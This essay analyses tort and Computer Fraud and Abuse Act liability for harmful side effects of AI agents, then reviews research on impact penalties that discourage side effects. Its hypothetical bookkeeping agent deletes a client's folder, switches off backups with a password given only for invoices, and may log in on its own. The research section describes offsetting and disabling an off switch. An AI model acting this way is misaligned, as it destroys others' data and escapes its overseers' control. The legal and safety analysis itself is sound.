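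In *Analog Analogies*, Brady and Stern trace the dispute to cases that predate the internet and to the drafting of the Restatements. They suggest that intention and custom could provide a firmer basis for deciding when unwanted contact is harmful. Custom would probably help an agent that reads a public page much as a person would, and count against one that empties a shared folder.

### When the property is the data

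Conversion is a more serious interference, and the defendant may have to pay the full value of the property. Deliberately destroying someone's property is a standard example. Courts traditionally limited conversion to tangible things, which made it hard to claim for a lost computer file.

New York's highest court removed much of that obstacle in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007). Louis Thyroff sold insurance for Nationwide and kept customer records and personal emails on a computer system he leased from the company. When Nationwide ended the relationship, it took back the system, and he lost access to everything on it. The court held that he could sue for conversion of the electronic records, because it saw no good reason for a document's protection to depend on whether its owner had printed it. The ruling covers electronic records that are indistinguishable from printed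 documents, and the court did not decide whether conversion applies to other kinds of virtual information.

In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit had likewise held that a domain name could be converted under California law. The company that registered the name had given it away after receiving a forged letter, and the court saw nothing unfair in holding the company responsible even if it was not at fault. The ruling helps a client whose folder an agent deletes by mistake, provided that somebody intended to delete that folder.

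English law went the other way in *OBG v Allan* (2007), where the House of Lords refused by three votes to two to extend conversion to intangible property such as contractual rights. The Court of Appeal followed the same approach in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), holding that a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database could not keep it until the publisher paid, because nobody can possess electronic data the way they can possess a book. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be personal property even if it is neither a tangible thing nor an enforceable right, the two traditional categories. The Act leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify and what remedies protect them.

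English claimants can avoid the difficulty by suing over the device that holds the data. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Saudi satirist living in London sued over Pegasus, spyware that infected two of his iPhones. Pegasus had written code to the phones' storage and used their microphones, cameras and batteries. Mr Justice Saini held that this was trespass to goods, the English name for the tort. A disk or memory chip is a physical object, so altering or erasing the data on it can be a trespass. The judge drew on *Thrifty-Tel* and on an English appeal that had treated the unauthorized deletion of files as wrongful interference with goods.

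The case gives future claimants only modest support, because Saudi Arabia took no part in the hearing and nobody argued its side. The satirist also did not claim a separate loss for the trespass.

Still, the English tort could be broader than the Californian one. An English textbook that Justice Brown quoted in *Hamidi* treats any unauthorized touching of goods as actionable without proof of damage, although others limit this to intentional contact. Mr Justice Saini also adopted the view in *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts* that even accessing a hard disk changes its configuration, at least temporarily. On that reasoning, an agent that reads a private file without permission might commit a trespass in England even if it would not in California. No English court has yet considered a program that entered a system unintentionally. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026),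 which discusses recent break-ins by AI agents, found no current cases on the point.

### The attempt to revive the tort against AI scrapers

AI companies use crawlers to collect text and images for training their models, and many website owners want to stop them. *In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that trespass to chattels should let owners do so. Atkinson treats the website as a whole, including its domain name and servers, as personal property with a single owner. On this view, courts have wrongly looked only at the copied content, which appears unharmed because the original stays in place. If an AI product answers people's questions with what its crawler collected, fewer people visit the site, and it loses the advertising or subscriptions that made it valuable. The Restatement lists loss of value separately from damage to condition, so Atkinson thinks existing law already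 covers this loss.

The proposal treats a crawler's unwanted visit as trespass only if the crawler gets around a sufficient technical barrier. Atkinson considers a service that blocks bots sufficient, but a login pop-up inadequate. He compares the crawler to someone who unzips a stranger's backpack to copy out a poem. The backpack's owner still has the poem, but most people would think the owner has a right to object.

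*Hamidi* is a serious obstacle to Atkinson's argument, which relies on the same Restatement comment about value that Justice Brown used for her toothbrush example in dissent. The majority required injury to the plaintiff's interest in its computers, and lost advertising revenue looks like an injury to the business rather than to that interest. A court could distinguish the cases because losing visitors makes a website less valuable, while annoying employees does not make a mail server less valuable. But it would have to accept that the website, and not merely the server, is the chattel. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) reports a more basic objection from the legal scholar Maurice Schellekens, that the tort covers only harm to the plaintiff's physical property.

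Federal copyright law is the other obstacle, because it overrides a state-law claim that amounts to a copyright claim under another name. Judge Whyte thought it did not override the trespass claim in *eBay*, because a right to keep others off one's computers is different from a right to stop them copying. Earlier that year, another federal court in California had reached the opposite result in a case involving Ticketmaster.

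Both obstacles came up when X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), he reasoned that X's claims about copying would give it something close to copyright ownership of posts that its users had written or that nobody could own. The trespass claim failed because X had alleged no impairment of its servers and its references to lost capacity were too vague, the judge wrote in a passage that Techdirt (2024) reproduces.

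X tried again, now alleging that scrapers used abnormal amounts of server capacity and made the service "glitchy" for users (MediaPost, *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*). The judge let the claims about servers proceed but not those about copying and reselling data. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) reports that the court later ruled for Bright Data without a trial because X could not show any actual damage.

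### Agents that change data

An agent that deletes records fits the tort much more easily than a crawler does. Deletion impairs the condition of whatever held the file and deprives the possessor of its use, while copying leaves the file unchanged. The *Hamidi* majority emphasized that Intel's hardware and software were undamaged, and a court would have difficulty saying the same of a database missing half its entries. Copyright is also less of a problem, since the complaint is about destroying a file rather than copying it.

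However, a change to data is not automatically harm. Hamidi's emails also changed the contents of Intel's disks, as every email does. If an agent renames a file and the owner restores the name in a minute, the loss is probably too small to count. The Restatement requires a loss of use long enough that the loss can be estimated. Deleting data that has a recent backup could fail that test too, although the owner could rely on the cost of restoring it. The majority refused to count money spent on preventing a trespass, but restoration repairs damage the trespass has already done.

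An agent that only reads will usually have to impair a system's performance before its user is liable in California. The Hamidi majority also observed that the messages had imposed no marginal cost on Intel. Many cloud services now add capacity automatically and charge by use, so a burst of requests may produce a larger bill instead of a slower website. A plaintiff could present that bill as the measurable loss that Intel lacked. This argument is better than eBay's, which relied on a proportional share of its whole system, though I don't expect every court to treat a bill as injury to a computer.

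### Whose intention counts

Under the older cases, defendants gain little by arguing only that a program made the contact. The callers in *Thrifty-Tel* did not dial each number by hand. Nobody at Bidder's Edge chose each of the 100,000 daily requests, but Judge Whyte still found the interference intentional. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* likewise states that running a web robot "is not an accidental act."

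But those defendants had chosen their targets. Bidder's Edge built its crawler to search auction sites and knew that eBay was one of them. A user who tells an agent to tidy a drive may not know that it will contact another company's server. Calling that contact intentional merely because the user meant to start the agent would extend the older cases well beyond their facts. It would also make users liable for nearly everything their agents access, since a mistake about permission is no defense.

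The Restatement's test of substantial certainty gives a more sensible answer. If a user knows that the agent will almost certainly change files on a particular drive, the user intends those changes, even if the agent picks the files. If the agent unexpectedly goes somewhere else, the user does not intend the contact, and the victim must rely on negligence or some other claim. The test is harder to apply to developers, because a developer with millions of customers may be practically certain that the agent will delete a stranger's file somewhere. The Restatement (Third) advises courts to require near certainty of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a localized area. Without this limit, every manufacturer that could predict accidents statistically would be an intentional wrongdoer.

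A court could instead look for intent in the agent and attribute it to the user, as it attributes an employee's acts to an employer. The trespass cases don't support this, because they treat programs as equipment. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the Ninth Circuit also called an agent a tool but left tort claims open.

### The deleted folder and the slow portal

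Act (a), the deletion of the client's folder, supports the stronger claim on harm. Permission to edit the records did not obviously include permission to destroy them, and *eBay* supports liability for going beyond the owner's consent. On intent, the bookkeeper asked the agent to tidy the drive and cut storage costs, which is hard to do without deleting something. A court could find that the bookkeeper was practically certain the agent would delete files there and was mistaken only about whose they were. If the agent was supposed only to compress files or move them to cheaper storage, the deletion looks more like an accident.

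The client also has to identify what it possessed. If the folder was on a hosting company's server, the client did not possess the damaged chattel. In New York, it could argue under *Thyroff* that the records themselves were its property. In England, it could not easily sue for conversion, and *Al-Masarir* would help only if the client had possessed the device, as the satirist possessed his phones.

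Act (c), the thousands of requests to the client's portal, raises the opposite difficulty. The portal slowed down for everybody, which resembles *Thrifty-Tel* more than *Hamidi*, and the number of requests matters less than their effect. The client would need server logs that show how long the slowdown lasted, that the agent caused it and what it cost, since X lost because it lacked this kind of proof. But the bookkeeper never mentioned the portal, so the contact was probably unintended unless the bookkeeper knew that the agent was likely to send it many requests to check for duplicates. The claim would be easier to prove if the client complained and the firm let the agent continue.

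## How courts came to define authorization, 2006 to 2022

A complaint from the client would also strengthen a claim under the CFAA, because a system owner can withdraw permission. The statute never defines authorization, so courts worked out its meaning, mostly in disputes over departing employees and unwelcome websites. They had to decide both who may enter a computer and who may impair the data or programs on it. The cases about impairment matter more for side effects, since an agent with a valid login has usually entered with permission.

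### Who may enter

Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes how federal appeals courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether people who are allowed to use a computer violate the CFAA by using it for a wrongful purpose. In the Seventh Circuit's *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin* (2006), Jacob Citrin had decided to leave his employer and go into business for himself, in breach of his contract. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that this disloyalty ended Citrin's authority to use the company's laptop.

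The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). Christopher Brekka worked for a company that ran an addiction treatment center in Nevada, and he emailed some of its financial and patient admissions documents to his own account. No contract or policy had forbidden this, but the company sued him after he left. The court held that people act "without authorization" if they never had permission to use the computer or if they use it after their employer has withdrawn permission. Authorization therefore depends on the employer's decision rather than the employee's state of mind. The court reasoned that an employee cannot easily tell when a private plan to leave turns ordinary computer use into a federal crime, and that doubts about a criminal statute should be resolved in the defendant's favor. The judges agreed that Brekka would have lacked authorization if he had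 logged in after leaving, but the company could not show that he had.

David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded former colleagues to send him names from its confidential database for a competing business. They had valid logins, but company policy barred them from disclosing the data. In 2012, in the first of two rulings in the case, the Ninth Circuit held 9–2 that they had not exceeded authorized access, because the phrase covers violations of limits on access to information, not on its use. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the government's reading would turn employees who play games at work into criminals, and noted that websites can change their terms of use at any time.

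The second ruling, in 2016, covered database searches the colleagues made after they had also left and Korn/Ferry had canceled their logins. They used the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to help. This time the court upheld Nosal's conviction, two to one. The assistant was allowed to use her own password, but the court held that only Korn/Ferry could restore access to people it had shut out. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, thought the ruling put anyone who borrows a relative's password with the relative's consent at risk of prosecution.

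The Ninth Circuit faced a similar conflict over permission in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website where people could manage several social network accounts together. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and in a 2008 promotion it used those accounts to message the users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, then blocked its IP address. Power switched addresses and continued.

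The court held that the users' consent had at first given Power at least arguable permission, and that breaking Facebook's terms of use would not by itself have violated the CFAA. After the letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's consent to fetch jewelry from a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which may then turn that person away. The ruling seems to give a platform a veto over any software its customers send, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished it in Amazon's suit over Perplexity's AI browser. Crocker (2026) welcomed that decision in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn't Violate*.

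### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court took up the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a license plate database in return for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren's login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access.

The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that people do not violate the CFAA by obtaining information for an improper purpose if they were authorized to obtain it for a proper one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Justice Amy Coney Barrett's reasoning depended partly on the word "so" in the statute, which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". She read "so" as referring to the method the statute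 had just described, using a computer that the person may access. Van Buren was entitled to get license plate records that way, whatever his reason.

This reading let the Court treat access "without authorization" and access that "exceeds" authorization alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that both now involve a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry into whether a person has permission to enter a system or part of it. A part can be as small as a file, a folder or a database.

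A password prompt counts as a gate. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether a contract or workplace policy can also be one, although Orin Kerr, whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged it to count only limits enforced by computer code. This leaves employers and website owners unsure whether a written rule such as "do not open the payroll folder" has any force under the CFAA if the folder is unlocked.

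The Ninth Circuit applied the test to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view and used it to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that it stop, and hiQ sued to preserve its access. The judges reasoned that a page open to everyone has no gate to lower, so LinkedIn's letter did not have the same effect as Facebook's letter to Power, which was working behind a login. The court decided only that hiQ had raised serious enough questions to keep a preliminary injunction, though Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not* (2022) presents the decision as a ruling that such collection is not hacking. The court also noted that website owners could still try a claim for trespass to chattels.

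### Should contract terms count?

The main objection to enforcing purpose limits and terms of use through the CFAA is that nearly everybody breaks them. The Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* lists looking up sports results during working hours, lying on a dating site and joining Facebook under a false name as examples. Few people read the terms they agree to. Prosecutors might never bring such cases, but people would have to rely on their restraint. A private company could also make conduct a federal crime by changing its terms of use.

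Owners can argue in response that a purely technical test leaves them unprotected against anyone they let in. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Van Buren*, relied on ordinary property law, under which permission is often limited to a particular purpose. A valet may drive a customer's car to a parking space but may not take it for a joyride. Technical limits are also cruder than the permissions people mean to give. A client that wants its bookkeepers to correct records may have to give them an editing right that also lets them delete records. A court that looked only at the settings would then enforce the options the service's designer chose to offer rather than the client's wishes.

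Project DISCO suggests a compromise based on the footnote. Contracts and policies might bind insiders, who accept them as part of a job or commercial deal, while outsiders would be liable only for crossing a technical barrier. This would protect most casual website visitors from liability, but not the employee who checks sports scores at work. EFF, the digital rights group, notes that the government argued in *Van Buren* that a rule against "using a confidential database" for private purposes was a limit on access, and that the Court refused to let the outcome depend on that wording. A company therefore cannot easily turn a rule about purpose into a limit on access by rephrasing it.

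Lower courts have since moved toward the technical test. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* reports that the Third Circuit, in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), found that employees with legitimate access did not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies when there was no "evidence of code-based hacking".

That is probably the right result for the access offenses, which can punish people who have done no harm. Owners can still sue an insider for breach of contract. If the insider deliberately destroys data, owners can also rely on the CFAA's separate damage offense, which a technical test for access does not narrow.

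### Who may damage

Someone fully authorized to access a system can still commit the damage offense in section 1030(a)(5)(A) by transmitting a program or command intended to cause damage without authorization.

The Seventh Circuit's decision about Citrin was partly about damage. His employer had lent him a laptop for recording data about properties it might buy. Before returning it, he erased everything, including data that would have revealed his own misconduct. The court explained that an ordinary deletion removes only a file's index entry, so the file is easy to recover. But Citrin had installed a program that overwrote the files, and the company had no copies.

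Citrin argued that erasing a file is not a "transmission". Judge Posner was reluctant to call every press of the delete key a transmission, but he held that loading the erasure program onto the laptop was one, whether the program came from the internet or a disk. His reluctance should rarely help someone whose agent works on a shared drive, because the agent sends its commands over a network to somebody else's server.

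Citrin also pointed to his contract, which allowed him to "return or destroy" the data when he left. Posner thought it very unlikely that the clause was meant to let Citrin destroy data the company wanted and had no copies of. Accounting firms often promise to delete a client's records when an engagement ends. By Posner's reasoning, such a promise would not cover the client's only copy.

In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use its data, even if nothing is deleted. After a home builder dismissed a worker, a union flooded the company with thousands of calls and emails by hiring an automatic dialing service and asking its members to "fight back". Customers could not get through to sales offices, and full inboxes stopped employees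 from sending or receiving business email.

The builder lost its separate claim for unauthorized access because it let anyone call or email without a password and did not allege that one or several messages would have been unauthorized. The English judges in *Lennon* had refused to consider the emails one by one. The Sixth Circuit instead considered the number of messages under damage. That seems a cleaner approach, since it is hard to call the thousandth message unauthorized when the mail server accepts messages from anyone.

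### *United States v. Thomas*

The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017) contains the fullest discussion of permission to damage a computer system. Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web hosting company, and could access any data and change any setting. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend sabotaging its systems. He deleted 625 files of backup history and the commands that ran future backups, and destroyed a virtual machine (a self-contained simulated computer) that backed up one of the servers. He put false contact details into the alert system so that nobody would hear about the problems, and changed a setting so that remote access would fail the next time someone restarted the system. He then left a resignation letter, and repairs cost the company more than $130,000.

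Thomas argued that no damage he caused while employed could be "without authorization". His job included deleting files and taking systems offline, and the CFAA defines damage as any impairment of data or systems, so his employer had authorized him to cause damage. He cited *Brekka*'s statement that a person without authorization has no rights, "limited or otherwise", to use the computer.

The Fifth Circuit accepted for the sake of argument that routine maintenance causes damage, but it rejected the conclusion. The court in *Brekka* had to distinguish people who enter without authorization from people who exceed it because the access offenses mention both, but the damage offense does not make that distinction. In (A), "without authorization" describes the damage and has its ordinary meaning, "without permission". The Fifth Circuit held that the offense covers intentional damage when there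 was no permission for "that particular act of damage".

A password or editing right may let a person delete data, but it doesn't authorize every deletion. A court still has to ask whether the owner agreed to the particular change. This is the main reason the damage cases apply better to an AI agent's side effects than the access cases do, since an agent typically has broad technical rights and a narrow task.

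The Fifth Circuit looked to the "expected norms of intended use", a phrase from an earlier access case, to decide what an owner has permitted. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but the judges thought it did not need one because no reasonable employee could suppose that the company wanted its backups stopped. Impairments that harm a system are much less likely to be authorized than those that benefit it. The court considered deleting old files to free up storage and taking a machine offline for maintenance to be beneficial.

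The court said that the requirement of intentional damage keeps the offense from covering largely innocuous conduct. That limits the risk that a test based on norms would bring back the problem with terms of use, because an employee who checks sports scores, for example, doesn't impair any data or system.

### Why intent limits the damage offense

The same requirement excludes most side effects. The Sixth Circuit took "intentionally" to mean with a conscious purpose of causing damage. The union did not need to know exactly how its campaign would affect the builder's email system, but slowing the system had to be one of its aims. The court found enough in the complaint, including the union's talk of fighting back, to suggest that it was.

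A test that requires a purpose to cause damage is harder to meet than the test for trespass, where near certainty is enough. A user who is practically certain that an agent will delete files does not meet it unless somebody wanted the data gone or the system impaired. According to a Senate report quoted in *Thomas*, insiders face criminal liability "only if they intend to cause damage to the computer".

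Juries usually infer intent from what a person did. At Thomas's trial, witnesses said his changes did not look like normal troubleshooting or a novice's mistakes, and he told the FBI he wanted to make his replacement's job harder. The inference is much weaker if an agent chose the steps. A user may only want a smaller bill, but if the agent disables backups and then deletes files, the record can look like sabotage.

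The law is also unsettled for a user who orders a folder deleted, honestly believing it belongs to the user's own firm. *Thomas* did not decide whether a defendant must know that permission is missing, because Thomas plainly knew. Some courts require more than a technical change to find damage. The Fifth Circuit cited one that looked for "some diminution in the completeness or usability" of the data. Under that test, an agent's merely moving a file might not count as damage.

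### What counts as loss after *Van Buren*

A victim suing under the CFAA usually also needs at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook met this minimum with the hours its employees spent investigating and responding to Power. The Supreme Court made such calculations more contentious in *Van Buren*. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes Justice Barrett's remark that damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files, of the kind that unauthorized users cause. She was using the civil provisions to support her reading of the access offense, not deciding a claim for loss, but lower courts have still treated the remark as a limit. This makes it difficult for a company to count lost customers or misused information as loss.

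The District of Delaware's *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025) shows how hard it can be to prove the $5,000 loss that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. Booking.com sold Ryanair flights through a vendor that made the bookings on the airline's website. Ryanair had sent letters demanding that the bookings stop, and used a program called Shield to block bots. Judge William Bryson applied a version of the gates test. Anyone could open most of the site, so entering those pages was not unauthorized. The payment page required an account, which Ryanair could refuse, so using that page after receiving the airline's letters could be unauthorized.

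In July 2024 a jury found for Ryanair and put its economic harm at exactly $5,000. Ryanair had claimed about $177,000. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict, after going through the costs one at a time:

| Cost | Ryanair's claim | The judge's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities online | $9,912 | No loss, since customers paid the fee |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | No evidence of how much time went on false data rather than late flights and other complaints |
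| Running Shield | $5,361.67 | At most $2,457.72, because Ryanair had no cost data for half the year |
| Booking database fees | $49,234 | No loss, since the fee was the same however a customer booked |

The remaining amount was less than half the minimum. Bryson had told the jury that a victim can count what it spends on responding to an offense, even when the offense broke nothing, provided that the spending addresses technological harm. In *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, McCarthy (2025) objects that this instruction contradicts *Van Buren* and lets a company create a loss by investigating an incident that did no harm.

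The statute supports the judge's instruction because it lists the cost of "conducting a damage assessment", which a victim often has to pay for before it knows whether anything is broken. McCarthy's objection is stronger against the cost of running Shield, a standing defense that Ryanair would presumably have needed anyway. In *Hamidi*, the Supreme Court of California refused to let Intel base a trespass claim on the cost of keeping messages out.

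Ryanair did better on damage, for which the statute sets no minimum. Booking.com's bookings included email addresses and card details that did not belong to the passengers. The District of Delaware found that adding inaccurate data impairs a database's integrity, even if the existing records stay the same. An agent that fills a supplier's system with wrong entries could therefore cause damage without deleting anything.

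The judge had also allowed Ryanair to hold Booking.com responsible for its vendor's access if Booking.com had directed, encouraged or induced it. A company that sends an agent to a forbidden page might be similarly liable, but the theory fits poorly when the agent goes there unprompted. The dispute then moved to the Third Circuit, where a July 2025 brief argued that the district court's reading of the CFAA would harm data journalists, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

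### The client's folder and backups

In act (a), the bookkeeper's agent deleted a folder that the client had shared for editing. The client has no claim under the access cases, because it had granted the access itself. It has a better argument under the damage cases. The firm could argue that the agent was only freeing up storage, which the Fifth Circuit regards as a benefit, but the court meant a benefit to the system's owner. Here the firm saved money while the client lost its records. Under the expected norms of bookkeeping, a right to edit would cover removing a duplicate entry but not emptying the folder, so the deletion was probably unauthorized. The claim still fails on intent, because nobody at the firm wanted the client's data gone.

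Whether act (b) involved unauthorized access is less certain. The client supplied its password so that the firm could download invoices, and the agent used it to switch off the account's backups. Under a purely technical test, the gate to the backup settings is up if the same login opens both pages. If contracts can be gates, the client's terms for sharing the password matter. "Use this for the billing pages only" marks off part of the account, much as a locked folder would, but "Use this to download invoices" describes a purpose, and after *Van Buren* a limit on purpose is unlikely to make the access unauthorized.

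On damage, act (b) closely resembles what Thomas did to ClickMotive's backups. Thomas disputed only whether he had permission, so the case is a good precedent for the client on permission but does not establish that stopping a backup is damage. No reasonable bookkeeper would take a password for invoices as permission to turn off the backups. Intent is again missing. Switching the backups on again costs very little, but the client might still meet the $5,000 minimum. If it hired a specialist to find out who had entered the account and what else had changed, a reasonable bill could count as loss.

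The position would change if the client had told the firm to stay out of the account and the firm had left the password saved in the browser. Under *Brekka* and *Power Ventures*, any later entry would be without authorization, so the two damage offenses that do not require intent to damage could apply. The client would still have to show that somebody intentionally accessed the account. That would be fairly easy if the firm knew the agent routinely logged in there, but not if the agent found the password on its own while the bookkeeper was at lunch.

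## Early research on machines that avoid side effects, 2016 to 2022

The client's damage claims under the CFAA fail mainly because nobody at the firm intended the harm. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers tried to design agents that would not cause this kind of accident. Most of them worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They found ways to measure how much an agent changes its surroundings, but mostly did not account for whether anyone had permitted the change.

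### An objective that mentions only one goal

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but would then have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an example closer to office work, in which an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily.

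Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing change in general. They reasoned that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. An impact penalty is a term in an agent's objective that subtracts reward for changing its surroundings. In simplified notation, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent this reward at each step:

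total reward = r − β × d(s; b)

The task reward for the latest action is r, the state of the world after that action is s, and b is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The penalty discourages change without forbidding it. With a suitable weight, the agent walks around a vase, since breaking it would save only a moment, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

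### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. An agent with this baseline can be penalized for changes that other people make. In a test that Krakovna and colleagues called Sushi, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking it off the belt. On a shared drive, an agent with the same baseline might undo a colleague's edits.

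The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. Under inaction the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation, which researchers call offsetting. An agent that deletes an obsolete file on request and then quietly restores it would also be offsetting.

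The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing in each.

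That remedy also has a gap, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrated in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent opens the door to go shopping, and unless it closes the door behind it, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. They therefore recommended comparing outcomes with inaction from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, replied that neither baseline distinguishes offsetting that people want, such as closing the door, from offsetting that defeats the task.

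### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018 to correct this:

RR(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum Σ runs over every state x. R(b; x) measures how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline, and R(s; x) measures how easily it can reach x from the actual state. If actions have predictable results and the shortest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R is 0. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only lost options, so the measure is the average loss across all states.

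Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

In these formulas, s is the state in which the agent chooses an action a, R(s, a) is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Dividing by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ, like β, is a weight the designer chooses. The vertical bars make gains in ability count as well as losses. Without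 them, an agent could disable its own off switch and receive no penalty, since staying on increases what it can do.

### Three files, one without a backup

Suppose a drive that only the agent uses contains files A, B and C. At each step, the agent can open, delete or restore one file, or do nothing. A and B have backups, but C does not, so the agent cannot restore it. Each file is either present or absent, which gives eight states. For the agent's first action, all three baselines are the state in which every file is present. The discount factor is 0.9.

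Deleting C makes the four states that contain C permanently unreachable. From the baseline, the agent could have reached them in 0, 1, 1 and 2 steps, so their reachabilities were 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, which add up to 3.61. Dividing that sum by the eight states gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.451. If the agent deletes A instead, the four states that contain A are each one step further away, so they lose a tenth of their reachability and the penalty is 0.045.

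To illustrate attainable utility preservation, suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth one point for opening a particular file once. If the agent does nothing now, it can open any of the files at the next step, so each goal is worth 0.9 and SCALE, their sum, is 2.7. Deleting file C reduces the value of its goal from 0.9 to 0. Deleting file A reduces the value of its goal only to 0.81, because the agent would have to restore the file before opening it.

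| Measure | Deleting A (backed up) | Deleting C (no backup) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline, 1 − R(s; b) | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Relative reachability | 0.045 | 0.451 |
| Attainable utility, PENALTY / SCALE | 0.033 | 0.333 |

All three measures penalize the loss of C ten times as heavily. The measures differ more when the agent deletes several files. If none of the files had a backup, the first measure would give a score of 1 whether the agent deleted one file or all three, while relative reachability would give 0.451 for one file and 0.766 for all three.

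The agent then weighs the penalty against the task reward. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default. If each deletion earned 0.1, the agent would gain about 0.08 by deleting A and lose about 0.12 by deleting C, so it would leave C alone. If each deletion earned 0.3, it would delete C too.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these methods in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reported that, with the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad behavior in the sushi test, the vase test and a test with a box that could get stuck in a corner. The measure based on returning to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline. The researchers had tuned β for each penalty using a score that reflected what the designers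 really wanted, and a designer who had such a score would hardly need the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds to see whether they trapped a crate, bumped into a person, disabled their off switch, put a rescued vase back in danger or blocked a moving pallet. Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five when the agent had a perfect model of its world. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate, although none of them described the crate.

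Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent. A simple penalty for changes from the starting state worked poorly when cells appeared at random, because an agent trained with it would destroy the "spawners" that produced new cells rather than let the cells grow.

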